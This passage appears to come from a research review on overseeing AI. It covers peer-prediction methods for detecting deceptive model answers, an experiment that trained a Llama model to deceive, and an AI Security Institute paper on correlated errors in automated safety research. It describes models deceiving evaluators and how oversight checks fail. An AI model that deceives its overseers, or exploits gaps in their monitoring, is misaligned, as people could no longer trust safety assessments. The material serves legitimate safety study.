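*Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which tests AI tools on economic theory, points out that peer-prediction schemes can sometimes reward participants as much in equilibria where nobody conveys any information as in honest ones. It also describes a failed attempt to design such a scheme for honest grading. The score did not depend on what each grader had seen, so a grader could do at least as well by always giving the same grade.

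In the main training experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to give deceptive answers. Training it on peer-prediction scores from a model with only 135 million parameters then recovered most of the lost accuracy. This worked better than having a 7-billion-parameter model judge the answers directly. They report that peer prediction detected deception better when the predicting model was much smaller than the models it scored. Their explanation is that a weak model cannot work out the answer itself, so an honest peer helps the weak model more and a dishonest one misleads it more.

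The detailed results for peer prediction are less regular. In a comparison of honest and deceptive copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the honest copy scored higher on 80% of questions with a 0.5-billion-parameter predictor, 44% with a 3-billion one and 74% with a 7-billion one. Direct judgements by a 7-billion-parameter model were also a better guide to correctness, with a correlation of 0.24 with correct answers, compared with at most 0.19 for peer prediction. Peer prediction was much more useful when the only available evaluator was very small.

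The method's reliability also depends on the subject. Average scores correlated with accuracy at 0.80 across mathematical topics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. When at least half of four participants were deceptive, a 7-billion-parameter predictor rewarded the deceptive ones, although a much smaller predictor often still rewarded the honest ones. An evaluation took roughly two to three times as much computing as direct judging. Developers could test the method on questions with known answers before using it elsewhere, but a good result in mathematics would be weak evidence that it works in history.

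### When no outcome settles the question

Some tasks never produce a result that shows whether the work was right. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, 2026) examines one such task, researching whether the next, more capable AI system is safe to deploy. Developers hope to use AI agents for this research, which ends in an overall assessment, such as the estimated probability that the new system is secretly pursuing its own goals.

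Bowkis and colleagues argue that this assessment could be badly wrong even if none of the agents is trying to sabotage it. Many of the tasks have no clear standard of success, and people's judgements about them are systematically flawed. Agents trained on those judgements will make mistakes that reviewers tend to miss. Some mistakes may also look nothing like human ones, and the agents' arguments may eventually be too difficult for people to follow.

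Combining papers creates a further problem, even if each one is sound given its stated uncertainty. Suppose ten papers support the conclusion that a system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if they share an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and all ten are wrong if it is false, the chance is at least 5%. Agents built from the same model are likely to share assumptions, and both they and their reviewers may fail to notice. Peer prediction may not help, because agents with the same mistaken assumption can predict one another very well.

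Human research has these weaknesses too, and later experiments have often corrected them. Bowkis and colleagues reply that this works when mistakes can be discovered safely, but an overconfident assessment could lead developers to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. They do not establish how common such errors would be, and people could still check much of the research, such as code and proofs. But checking those parts cannot validate the overall judgement drawn from them.

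To prepare agents for tasks that people cannot reliably judge, developers could train them on similar tasks that people can judge and hope that the skill carries over, but they would have no direct way to find out whether it had. Developers could instead divide the task into easier questions, as debate does. Some of those questions would still require difficult judgements, and existing methods cannot satisfactorily combine answers whose errors are related.

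For research on these problems, Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't, and finished research projects whose results the agents have not seen. One team could have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and another could try to find them with AI help. Such experiments would allow a with-and-without test because someone knows the right answers. Applying the results to questions that no expert can settle would still require judging whether the two kinds of task are similar enough, which these experiments can't check.
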